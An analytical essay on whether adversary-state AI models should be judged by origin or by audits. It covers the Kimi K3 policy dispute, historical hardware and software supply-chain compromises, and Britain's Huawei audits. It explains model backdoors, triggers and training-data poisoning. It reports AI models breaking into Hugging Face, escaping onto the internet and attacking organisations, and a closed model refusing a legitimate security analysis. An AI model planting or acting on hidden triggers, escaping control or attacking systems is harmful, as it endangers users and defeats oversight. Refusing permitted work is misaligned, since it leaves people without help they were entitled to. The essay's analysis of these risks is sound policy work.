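# Should an AI model's country of origin outweigh its audit results? The supply-chain risk of models from adversary states

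## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Many companies outside China now build products on Chinese AI models that anyone can download. The models are cheap, and the best come close to the leading American ones. They also come from an adversary state, meaning a country that a government has formally listed as a foreign adversary; American bills on the subject name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Buyers of such a model face a supply-chain risk, meaning that someone with access to the product before it reached them may have altered it to spy, sabotage or deny service. Governments and companies disagree about how to judge that risk. Those who take the precautionary position consider a model's origin in an adversary state reason enough to exclude it from some or all uses, whatever an examination of the model finds. Those who take the empirical position would apply the same tests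 to every model and decide by the results.

### Kimi K3 and the letters of July 2026

The dispute sharpened in July 2026. On July 16 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a price far below that of comparable American models. On July 27 Moonshot made the model free to download, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recounts. By then parts of the Trump administration were again looking for ways to stop American companies from using Chinese models. Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes their earlier attempts. Officials had considered putting several Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organisations under trade restrictions, or issuing a security advisory against them. They had also considered an order that would let American companies host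 Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked each plan, but some of those colleagues had since left. According to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), the aims this time were to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and to keep the American lead.

Officials also accused Moonshot of theft, alleging that it had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and Moonshot denied having done it. Whether or not it is true, the charge concerns how Moonshot obtained its capabilities and is little evidence of what the model might do to the people who run it.

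The technology industry answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original is dated July 24 and has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir. Accounts of the letter differ on the date and the number of signatories, and others kept adding their names. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* gives an early count of 77. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on August 2, and Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 270 as of August 3. Google and OpenAI joined late, although both sell mostly closed models. DoorDash, the food delivery company, also joined late, while two committees of the House of Representatives were investigating its use of Chinese models.

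The signatories of the industry letter ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models, and they never mention China. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* describes a separate, blunter letter in which almost 200 startups asked for continued American access to open models already available worldwide. The two letters are easy to confuse, and Just Security quotes the startups' words as if they came from the industry letter.

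### Weights, hosting, backdoors and audits

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, which the model learns in training and which determine how it responds to any input. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 as the base for its proprietary coding model.

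Open-weight is a weaker term than open-source, because a fully open-source developer also publishes the training data and code. KrASIA notes that the Chinese developers at the centre of the debate all withhold their training data, so users get the trained weights without a record of what shaped them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

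A self-hosted model runs on machines that the user controls, while a hosted model runs on someone else's. Someone who types a question into a Chinese developer's own app is using a hosted model, and the question goes to servers that the developer controls. If an American cloud company hosts the same model, the question goes to that company instead. Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, self-hosted a model in July 2026 after a model that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. It first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but that model mistook the request for an attempt at hacking and refused. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, running it on its own infrastructure.

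A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately places in a model and that appears only under certain conditions. The input or circumstance that activates it is the trigger. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless a prompt names a particular power company, in which case it leaves a hole that an attacker can use. One way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding material to the training data to change what the model learns. War on the Rocks cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. Testers who do not know the trigger may see nothing wrong, and the model can still pass leading safety benchmarks. Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, is more sceptical. In a KrASIA article, he says that current models struggle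 to retain conditional triggers reliably and that he knows of no documented case of anyone doing this deliberately.

An audit is any systematic examination of a model, whether the auditor tests its behaviour or inspects its weights, files or training records. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, audited GLM-5.2 by testing its behaviour. Its staff measured the model's general and hacking abilities, checked which dangerous requests it would assist with, and tried to hijack it. DoorDash inspects model files by computing a cryptographic hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody tampered with the model after the developer published the fingerprint, but it cannot show what the developer put in the model before then.

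### Three risks that self-hosting affects differently

When the House investigation opened in April 2026, Representative John Moolenaar described Chinese models in a single statement as products of censorship, carriers of hidden vulnerabilities and a way for user data to reach the Chinese government. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* quotes the statement in full. Public argument often combines these complaints, though they have different remedies.

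Data exposure depends on how a model is hosted. If a company sends its customers' messages to a server in China, the server's operator holds them and Chinese law can compel it to hand them over. Self-hosting removes this risk. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told KrASIA that with a self-hosted model such a transfer "simply cannot happen". That is right about the weights, which are only numbers, but a download can also include executable code. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used model-loading library that could let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code on the user's machine. A self-hosted model with internet access and a backdoor could also, in principle, send data out by itself.

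Self-hosting a model does not remove hidden behaviour, because the behaviour is in the weights that the user copies. It does let an administrator cut the model's network access, limit the tools it can use and log what it does. Those measures help prevent a model from sending secrets out, but they help much less against the coding assistant imagined above, which can write a flawed program without a network connection.

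Political bias and weak safeguards also remain, but testers can detect them. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, notes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that a Chinese model running on an American server may still deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. He also cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in the text they read. A company that knows of such defects can filter the outputs, retrain the model or choose another one. The distinction between these defects and hidden behaviour is not always clear, however. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, was more likely to write insecure code when prompts touched on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The finding does not establish whether this was intentional.

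### The case for judging by origin

The most prominent advocates of the precautionary position are Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee. They published the results of their seven-month investigation on November 20 in a joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

The chairmen begin with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. The House intelligence committee warned against both in 2012. Small and rural carriers kept buying the equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Drones from the Chinese company DJI spread similarly among police departments, farmers and power companies before the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder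 to remove than either. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

They add that the developers increasingly answer to Beijing, and that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Together, these points make a serious argument for judging a model by its origin. An audit that finds nothing doesn't settle whether the model is safe, and the longer a buyer waits, the more it costs to remove the model. The buyer therefore has to decide based on what it can know at the start, namely who built the model and which government can give its builders orders. Remler's longer study, *Red Lines* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces the most significant risks to the political system that builds and shapes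 the models. If that is correct, a clean audit of one model gives little reason to trust the next, because the same party-state shapes both.

The chairmen want Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not ask for a general ban. In their July letter to DoorDash, quoted in a House Homeland Security Committee press statement, they acknowledged that companies have practical reasons for choosing these models, including lower cost and less reliance on a few proprietary suppliers.

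Uren finds their treatment of the security risks "a bit handwavy". He objects that any AI system may have problems that are hard to detect, and that companies should allow for them wherever a model was made. The objection has some force, because undetectability alone cannot single out China. The argument also needs the claim that a Chinese developer is more likely than an American one to plant something. That claim has to rest on law, incentives and past conduct, because nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. The news site Rest of World reported the lack of documented backdoors in August, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026).

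### The case for judging by tests

Just Security's article is the clearest statement of the empirical position. It proposes testing all models, before and after release, for risks to cybersecurity, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Regulators would allow any model that passed into the American market, whether it came from Beijing or San Francisco, and bar any that failed. They could also withdraw a model if later testing exposed a flaw.

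Much of the support for this comes from American models. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had escaped onto the internet and attacked three organisations. Neither company noticed at the time. A rule based on origin would have allowed all of these models. Testing Chinese models is also feasible, since American government testers have already published a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. Beijing could not easily call the requirement unfair, because China makes every developer, foreign or domestic, submit a model for content review before offering it to the Chinese public. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that anyone can examine open weights, including American security researchers, and that restrictions would hide the models from Americans while leaving them available to everyone else.

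The list of tests is weak because it includes no search for targeted sabotage, which is what the precautionary side fears most. A model could have modest hacking skills, refuse all questions about pathogens, stay inside its test environment and still carry a backdoor aimed at one power company. The article concedes that passing would not guarantee safety but maintains that testing would reduce the risk to a manageable level. Whether that holds for deliberate compromise depends on the detection rate, the share of compromised models that an audit would flag. If the rate is high, a clean audit is strong evidence that a model is not compromised, and origin matters little. A clean audit with a low detection rate should barely change a buyer's earlier estimate of the risk, which should depend heavily on origin.

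### Positions in between

Remler wants the government to test Chinese models first and restrict them later. It would test them within days of release and publish the results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would then write standards for what makes a model trustworthy, which would apply to American and foreign models alike. Finally, the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, using the test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict. Remler opposes a quick ban because it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, and because without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He expects that no current Chinese model would come close to meeting the standards. He also lists the presence of backdoors among the things that testers can measure, which is the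 most contestable part of his plan.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the industry letter, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, and he thinks American businesses' use of Chinese models has no bearing on that danger. He also worries about criminals and terrorists misusing capable models, but they would ignore a ban on business use. Neither concern is a supply-chain risk in the sense used here, so his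 statement largely does not address the chairmen's question about hidden compromise. Just Security welcomes his call for testing but suspects that action on distillation would indirectly ban Chinese competitors.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, favours a lighter remedy. He told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out of a Chinese model after its release, and that labels can show customers which products contain one. Remler considers labels meaningless unless public evaluations give them context. Retraining suits a bias that testers have already seen, but it is much less certain to remove a backdoor, because the developers would not know what they were trying to remove.

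## What past hardware and software compromises show about origin

The two committee chairmen's examples, Huawei, ZTE and DJI, show how expensive it is to remove a supplier's products late. As the chairmen describe them, these cases involve dependence on a supplier, not sabotage that got past an inspector. Supporters of the precautionary position therefore have to rely on an older record of compromised hardware and software to show both that audits miss deliberate tampering and that knowing the maker's nationality would have alerted the buyer to what the audit missed. That record supports the first claim much better than the second.

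### Crypto AG and its hidden owners

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which governments bought to keep diplomatic and military messages secret. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, reconstructed its history from an internal CIA account and a parallel German one. The firm sold to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy it together for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and shares that carried no owner's name, and only one member of the new board knew who owned the company. According to Crypto Museum, each agency held half until June 1994, when the CIA became the sole owner. The CIA kept the business running until 2018.

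Codebreakers at the American and German agencies designed the encryption schemes themselves and gave them to Crypto's engineers as finished blueprints. They wanted weaknesses that were "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and that the company could pass off as ordinary mistakes if anyone found them.

Some of Crypto's own engineers found the weaknesses in its machines. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed them in machines in Damascus without permission. The chief executive fired him in 1977, after the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. Mengia Caflisch, hired the next year, worked out with a colleague that they could break one model by comparing about 100 characters of enciphered text with the original. She later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it couldn't break it. The company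 had built 50 machines with the algorithm before management noticed, and it sold those to banks to keep them away from foreign governments.

Crypto AG's customers had less evidence about its machines. In 1982, Argentina became convinced that the machines had let the British read its messages during the Falklands War. The company sent its scientific adviser, a Swedish mathematician working for the CIA. He blamed an outdated speech scrambler and said the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying from the company.

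*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, describes how Swiss officials tried and failed to establish whether Crypto AG had weakened the devices it exported. In 1977 a former head of research at the firm told the federal police that German and American agencies owned it and had it do so. The army's signals office needed an exported machine to examine but did not get a suitable one until 1982. A year later its specialists reported that they could not prove the charge, but could not finally refute it either, because the machine's circuitry did not match its manual.

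A second police inquiry, in 1994 and 1995, also looked into Crypto's ownership. Officers questioned Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman whom Iran had jailed for nine months as a suspected spy, and 20 other people connected with the company. They traced the ownership no further than a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since the autumn of 1993, but kept this from the country's political leaders during the inquiry.

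So a technical examination of the machine and an inquiry into who controlled its maker both failed. The second failure is a problem for an origin rule, which assumes that the buyer can find out where a product really comes from. The full story emerged only in February 2020, about 50 years after the purchase, when journalists published parts of the leaked histories.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto because they correctly suspected its ties to the West. This is probably the best historical evidence for the precautionary position, since both governments protected themselves by distrusting the supplier without waiting for a technical finding. But they distrusted this particular company's connections rather than its nationality, which reassured buyers because Switzerland was neutral.

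GPDel found that Crypto had never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices they bought and even influence their design. The committee concluded that the federal government could get secure encryption only from domestic suppliers that develop and build in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Yet a different Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including its intelligence services. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) adds that Swiss broadcasters later identified this firm as Omnisec, and that its customers also included the bank UBS. Swiss officials discovered the weakness sometime between 2002 and 2008 and closed it. They were protected by having the skill and access needed to test the machines. Domestic origin helped with the access but didn't prevent the government from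 buying insecure devices.

### American equipment that the NSA opened or weakened

Tampering can also happen after a sound product has left the factory. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes how its staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to surveillance targets. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed hidden devices that would later connect back to the NSA, then repacked it and sent it on. One shipment was bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which wanted it for the country's internet backbone. When the implant connected several months later, NSA analysts found that Syria's mobile phone network used the same backbone, and they began collecting call records that showed who spoke to whom and where the callers were.

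The German magazine Der Spiegel had already reported the practice in December 2013. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter article itself, which was among the documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* summarises his account that the NSA routinely did this to American-made equipment on its way abroad. The American network company Cisco, whose products were among those named in the press, objected. In *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*, its general counsel wrote that the company does not work with any government to weaken its products, and asked governments not to interfere with lawful deliveries. If that is accurate, an audit of Cisco's factory and source code would have found nothing wrong, because any tampering happened later, in transit. The newsletter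 does not record whether the Syrians inspected the equipment when it arrived.

A third American case began in a published standard. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict, and Dual_EC_DRBG, usually shortened to Dual EC, is a method for generating them that the NSA designed and NIST, the American standards institute, adopted. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, explain its flaw. The method uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy and working backwards to the number is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number s, called its state. In each round it does two things:

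- it takes most of the first coordinate of sQ as its random output;
- it takes the first coordinate of sP as its next secret state.

Suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover the point sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the two bytes that the generator leaves out. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and the first coordinate of sP is the next state, which makes every later "random" number predictable. The generator looks sound to anyone without d, as far as is publicly known, and no amount of testing its output would reveal whether somebody holds d.

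The researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2008 Juniper Networks, an American company, nevertheless built Dual EC into ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the method and that some engineers were uneasy about it. Juniper chose its own Q, and in 2013 it said publicly that the firewalls were safe because a second generator processed the output before anyone saw it.

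That was wrong. Checkoway and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found that the two routines shared a counter. The first routine set the counter to 32, and the second could run only while it was 31 or less, so the second never ran. As a result, the firewalls sent out raw Dual EC output. In the same 2008 release, Juniper had also lengthened a random value that each firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the roughly 26 bytes an attacker needs. The researchers do not establish whether anyone intended this combination.

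In 2012, intruders broke into Juniper and replaced Q, a value in its encryption code, with one of their own. The swap changed only a few constants in the code. Anyone who knew the matching secret value, d, could then decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers. Juniper found the change in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015. Two people involved in the company's investigation told Bloomberg that the intruders belonged to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. According to CyberScoop, nobody has publicly confirmed this. In a 2020 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper's general counsel mentioned a nation-state hacking unit but did not name it.

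The risk suggested by Juniper's nationality thus depended on the buyer. A foreign government choosing a firewall in 2008 had some reason to be wary of an American one that used an NSA design. An American company had no such reason, yet after 2012 the people able to read its traffic were quite possibly working for China.

### Break-ins at trusted suppliers

The other well-known cases are break-ins, in which the attacker had no authority over the vendor. In 2017, hackers from Russian military intelligence took control of the update system for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies used to file their taxes. The security firm ESET later found a backdoor in at least three updates, the earliest from April of that year. On June 27, the hackers used this access to release NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine to multinational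 firms such as the shipping company Maersk, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. The compromise had lasted about ten weeks by then, and most victims learned of it when their computers stopped working. There is no publicly known outside audit of the updates from before the attack.

SolarWinds, a Texan company, sells software called Orion for managing computer networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service entered its systems in 2019 and planted a tool on the machine that turned Orion's source code into the finished program. Whenever SolarWinds built a new version, the tool briefly swapped in an altered file and then restored the original, so a reviewer reading the stored source code would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the altered program as its own, so it passed customers' authenticity checks. It would also have passed a hash comparison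 like the one DoorDash makes with model files. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates from March 2020. The hackers then exploited a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

FireEye, an American security firm and one of those victims, uncovered the operation in December 2020. Its staff had noticed an unfamiliar device registered to an employee's account and traced the intrusion to Orion.

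For years one volunteer, a Finn named Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like test data. A script needed to activate it appeared only in the packaged release, so people who read the public repository did not see that script.

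Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later, after wondering why remote logins on his test machine took half a second longer than they should. By then several test versions of Linux contained the altered release, but the stable versions that most servers run did not. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was or which government, if any, was behind the name. Freund could trace the fault because the software was open to him, but reviewers with the same access had already let it through.

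### The disputed Supermicro story

A story about Chinese spy chips is often listed with these cases, but it is disputed and should carry less weight. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had got tiny chips onto server circuit boards while subcontractors in China were making them for Supermicro, a Californian company. The magazine said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusually specific terms. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired to examine its boards found no malicious hardware.

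Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer article in 2021, in which more sources described American investigations of Supermicro. Supermicro rejected that account too. No one has publicly produced one of the chips. The attack as described is feasible, and if it happened, the place of manufacture would have been a better warning than the brand's nationality. On the public evidence, the case should not count for or against either position.

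### Which cases an origin rule would have caught

The table sorts the established cases by whether the attacker's state had power over the vendor and whether the vendor's nationality would have been a warning sign to the buyer. Juniper has two rows because two parties were involved.

| Case | Vendor's home | Who was responsible | Did that state have power over the vendor? | Would the vendor's nationality have warned the buyer? |
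|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Switzerland | CIA and West German BND | Not by law, but as secret owners | No, neutrality reassured buyers |
| Omnisec | Switzerland | Not publicly established | Unknown | No |
| Intercepted routers | United States | NSA | Yes, but it went around the vendor | Yes, for a buyer such as Syria |
| Dual EC at Juniper, 2008 | United States | NSA designed the method | Yes, and influence as a large customer | Yes, for a foreign government |
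| Replaced constant at Juniper, 2012 | United States | Hackers suspected of working for China | No | No |
| M.E.Doc | Ukraine | Russian military intelligence | No | No |
| SolarWinds | United States | Russian foreign intelligence | No | No |
| XZ Utils | Volunteers, led from Finland | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The last column contains no useful warning for an American buyer. A rule against vendors from adversary states would have admitted every product in the table, and a purchasing officer who relied on that rule might have installed Orion with more confidence than it deserved. The two warnings based on nationality were for foreign buyers of American equipment.

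A less famous case supports an origin rule better. In 2020 the security firm Trustwave examined tax software from the Chinese company Aisino, which a bank in China had told one of Trustwave's clients to install. The software came with a hidden program that gave an outside party full control of the computer. Trustwave could not establish who had ordered this or why. Caution about Chinese software would have been justified but of limited use, because the client had to install the tax software to pay its taxes in China.

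### The argument from legal compulsion

Defenders of the precautionary position have a good reply to the evidence in the table. Russia had to break into SolarWinds because SolarWinds does not take orders from Moscow. A state that can give orders to a vendor can instead have the vendor's own engineers make the change and keep quiet about it, leaving no intruder's traces for a firm like FireEye to follow. On this view, the break-ins show what a foreign government will do when it lacks a compliant supplier, and Beijing would have a compliant supplier in a Chinese developer.

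The American cases support part of this, since governments do use the suppliers within their reach, and the CIA valued Crypto enough to run it for almost half a century. But as far as is publicly known, none of the cases involved a legal order to the vendor. The CIA bought Crypto. The NSA worked through a standards body and, according to a 2013 Reuters report, paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA tampered with Cisco's equipment by opening the shipping boxes. Legal power over a vendor makes tampering easier, but a determined state has several other methods, some of which also work on foreign vendors.

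The argument about China usually rests on the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand this help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 28 provides for up to 15 days' detention for people who obstruct the agencies' work. The law does not mention backdoors or the alteration of products.

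Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist in Chinese security policy, argued soon after the law passed that it went further than China's earlier security laws because it obliged companies to help with offensive intelligence work as well as defence. But two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun concluded, in a declaration that Huawei submitted to American regulators in 2018, that nothing in Chinese law would let the government order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. They relied on the limits the law places on the agencies.

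Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, thought the declaration missed the question that matters to a foreign buyer, which is whether a company could refuse if the Communist Party insisted. He saw no reason to think that statutes or courts would protect one that refused. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center criticizes how foreigners read Article 7. He regards it as a general statement of duty, similar to clauses in many other Chinese laws, and doubts that it gave the state much power it lacked before. Neither scholar thinks the state's hold over companies depends on this one law, so quoting Article 7 adds little to the precautionary case. The stronger argument is that a Chinese developer has no independent court where it could challenge an unwelcome order.

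For an American agency, that is a real difference between a Chinese and an American supplier, because the agency need not fear its own government's power over a vendor in the same way. The difference is less clear for a buyer in a third country. The table gives Brazil or Indonesia reason to ask the same question about American suppliers, and the Swiss committee chose to distrust foreign suppliers generally. A government's power to compel a vendor is also not evidence of how often it uses that power. An order to sabotage a popular product would put a whole export industry at risk if it became public. That might deter Beijing, although the risk of exposure did not stop the CIA.

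### Why the record yields no base rate

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, so they are a poor guide to how common tampering is or which countries' products contain more of it. The number of known cases from a country equals the number of products it sells, multiplied by the share that someone has compromised and by the share of those compromises that comes to light. The count alone doesn't show how large each factor is.

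Suppose two countries each sell 1,000 products. Twenty of the first country's products are compromised, and investigators discover one in ten of those. Four of the second country's are compromised, and investigators discover half. Each country has two known cases, although a product from the first is five times as likely to be compromised. These figures are invented, but the historical record does not rule out a difference that large in either direction.

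Some compromises are also more likely to be discovered than others. The interceptions and the full story of Crypto AG became public through leaked secret documents, most of them American. Nobody has published a comparable internal history of a Chinese operation to control a vendor. NotPetya was noticed because it destroyed data, but a quiet change that a vendor made on its own government's orders would be among the hardest to discover. The shortage of Chinese examples is therefore only weak evidence that there are none. It also doesn't show that many exist and are well concealed.

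The same difficulty affects the claim that audits fail. The famous compromises became known because they got through, and a vendor that catches a tampered file before release has little reason to publicise it. Not all of them defeated an examination designed to find them. The Swiss engineers who took a Crypto machine apart in 1983 were looking for rigging and could not tell whether it was rigged. Juniper's reviewers did find the replaced constant, after three years. The SolarWinds tampering took place on the build machine, which a review of the stored source code would not have covered.

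## How Britain audited Huawei and the United States excluded Kaspersky

The Swiss specialists who took a Crypto machine apart in 1983 had one device and a manual that did not match it. Britain's examiners of Huawei equipment had far more, including source code, their own laboratories and nearly ten years before the government changed its policy. The United States excluded the products of Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, without first finding anything wrong in them. The British and American cases are the fullest trials of auditing and exclusion before AI, although Britain never relied on tests alone.

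### The evaluation centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. By then, British officials had been managing Huawei's role in the country's telephone networks for several years. Huawei owned the centre and agreed a budget with it each year. But all its staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance Britain requires of its own intelligence officers, and GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. Four recruits had failed the vetting in the previous two years and had to leave.

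From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the work. Its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, and its deputy chair was a senior Huawei executive. GCHQ made the final decision in any disagreement. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with the centre's spending, hiring or choice of work, and had no major concerns.

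Huawei had to give the centre source code, equipment and technical information on request. The centre's engineers examined products individually and as parts of a replica network. In 2018 they completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger network designs. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least every two years. NCSC staff also visited Huawei's offices in China. In Shanghai in June 2018, they picked a common software component and had Huawei's engineers look it up in the live development database. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions of the component, including some with known security flaws.

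### Defects, and code that nobody could match to the product

In July 2018 the Board reported that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the national security risks from Huawei's equipment. Much of the problem lay in the step that turned the code the centre read into the programs the networks ran. An auditor can check this step by rebuilding the binary, the machine-readable file the equipment uses, from the source code and comparing it with the version the vendor ships.

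The centre and Huawei tried this with four products from different parts of the company. By mid-2018 they had succeeded with one, but British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with the other software in their networks. The causes had more to do with sloppy engineering than malice. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code, and the centre could not easily recreate many of the build environments. Huawei's headquarters had also been sending the centre incomplete packages of source code. It replaced them all by the end of 2017, and every new package contained more code.

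The code was also poor. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* compares two major versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four different releases, along with 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut the full copies to six in the later version, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had redefined a safe command so that it ran an unsafe one. The Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators.

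The NCSC nevertheless did not believe that the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, and attributed them to poor engineering and poor basic security habits. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors, but this does not follow from the NCSC's judgement, which covered only the defects that the centre had found. The centre also could not show that the code it had read was the code in the networks. A deliberate flaw disguised as a mistake, as at Crypto AG, would be hard to pick out among several hundred accidental ones. However, a capable attacker from any country could exploit equipment this faulty without Huawei's help, so the vendor's nationality would not affect that risk.

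Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years improving its software. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, by the end of 2020 Huawei had delivered eight product builds whose source code the centre could link to the finished product, and it had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year. The NCSC still saw no overall improvement in the software's quality. The audits therefore worked well for getting known faults repaired, but much less well as proof that there were no others.

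The centre also still depended on the company it was auditing. In 2020 a contractual matter limited, in practice, which products the NCSC could choose for the centre to analyse, and the Board objected.

### Why Britain excluded Huawei in 2020

In January 2020, ten months after the second critical report, the government decided to restrict Huawei rather than ban it. The NCSC (2020) classed it as a "high risk vendor" and advised operators to keep it out of the core of the network, where the most sensitive functions are. Operators could use its equipment for at most 35% of the outer parts of their 5G and full-fibre networks, and not near certain sites important to national security.

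The NCSC took origin into account when it judged whether a vendor was high-risk. It considered how much influence the home government had over the company, whether that government could mount cyber attacks on Britain, and whether its laws allowed it to direct the company in ways that conflicted with British law. It also considered the quality of the vendor's engineering and its past behaviour. In Huawei's case it cited both China's National Intelligence Law and the centre's findings. British officials gave Huawei special inspection because of its origin, and used the results to help decide how much of its equipment they could tolerate. They did not offer this arrangement to every Chinese supplier. In April 2018 the NCSC advised operators against using ZTE's equipment at all, and it held that no network could safely contain two high-risk vendors.

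The United States made the decisive change in May 2020. It had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but the company coped by stockpiling parts and replacing many American components with its own designs. On May 15, 2020, the Commerce Department blocked this workaround by requiring manufacturers anywhere in the world to get an American licence to make chips to Huawei's designs if they used American technology, as practically all of them did.

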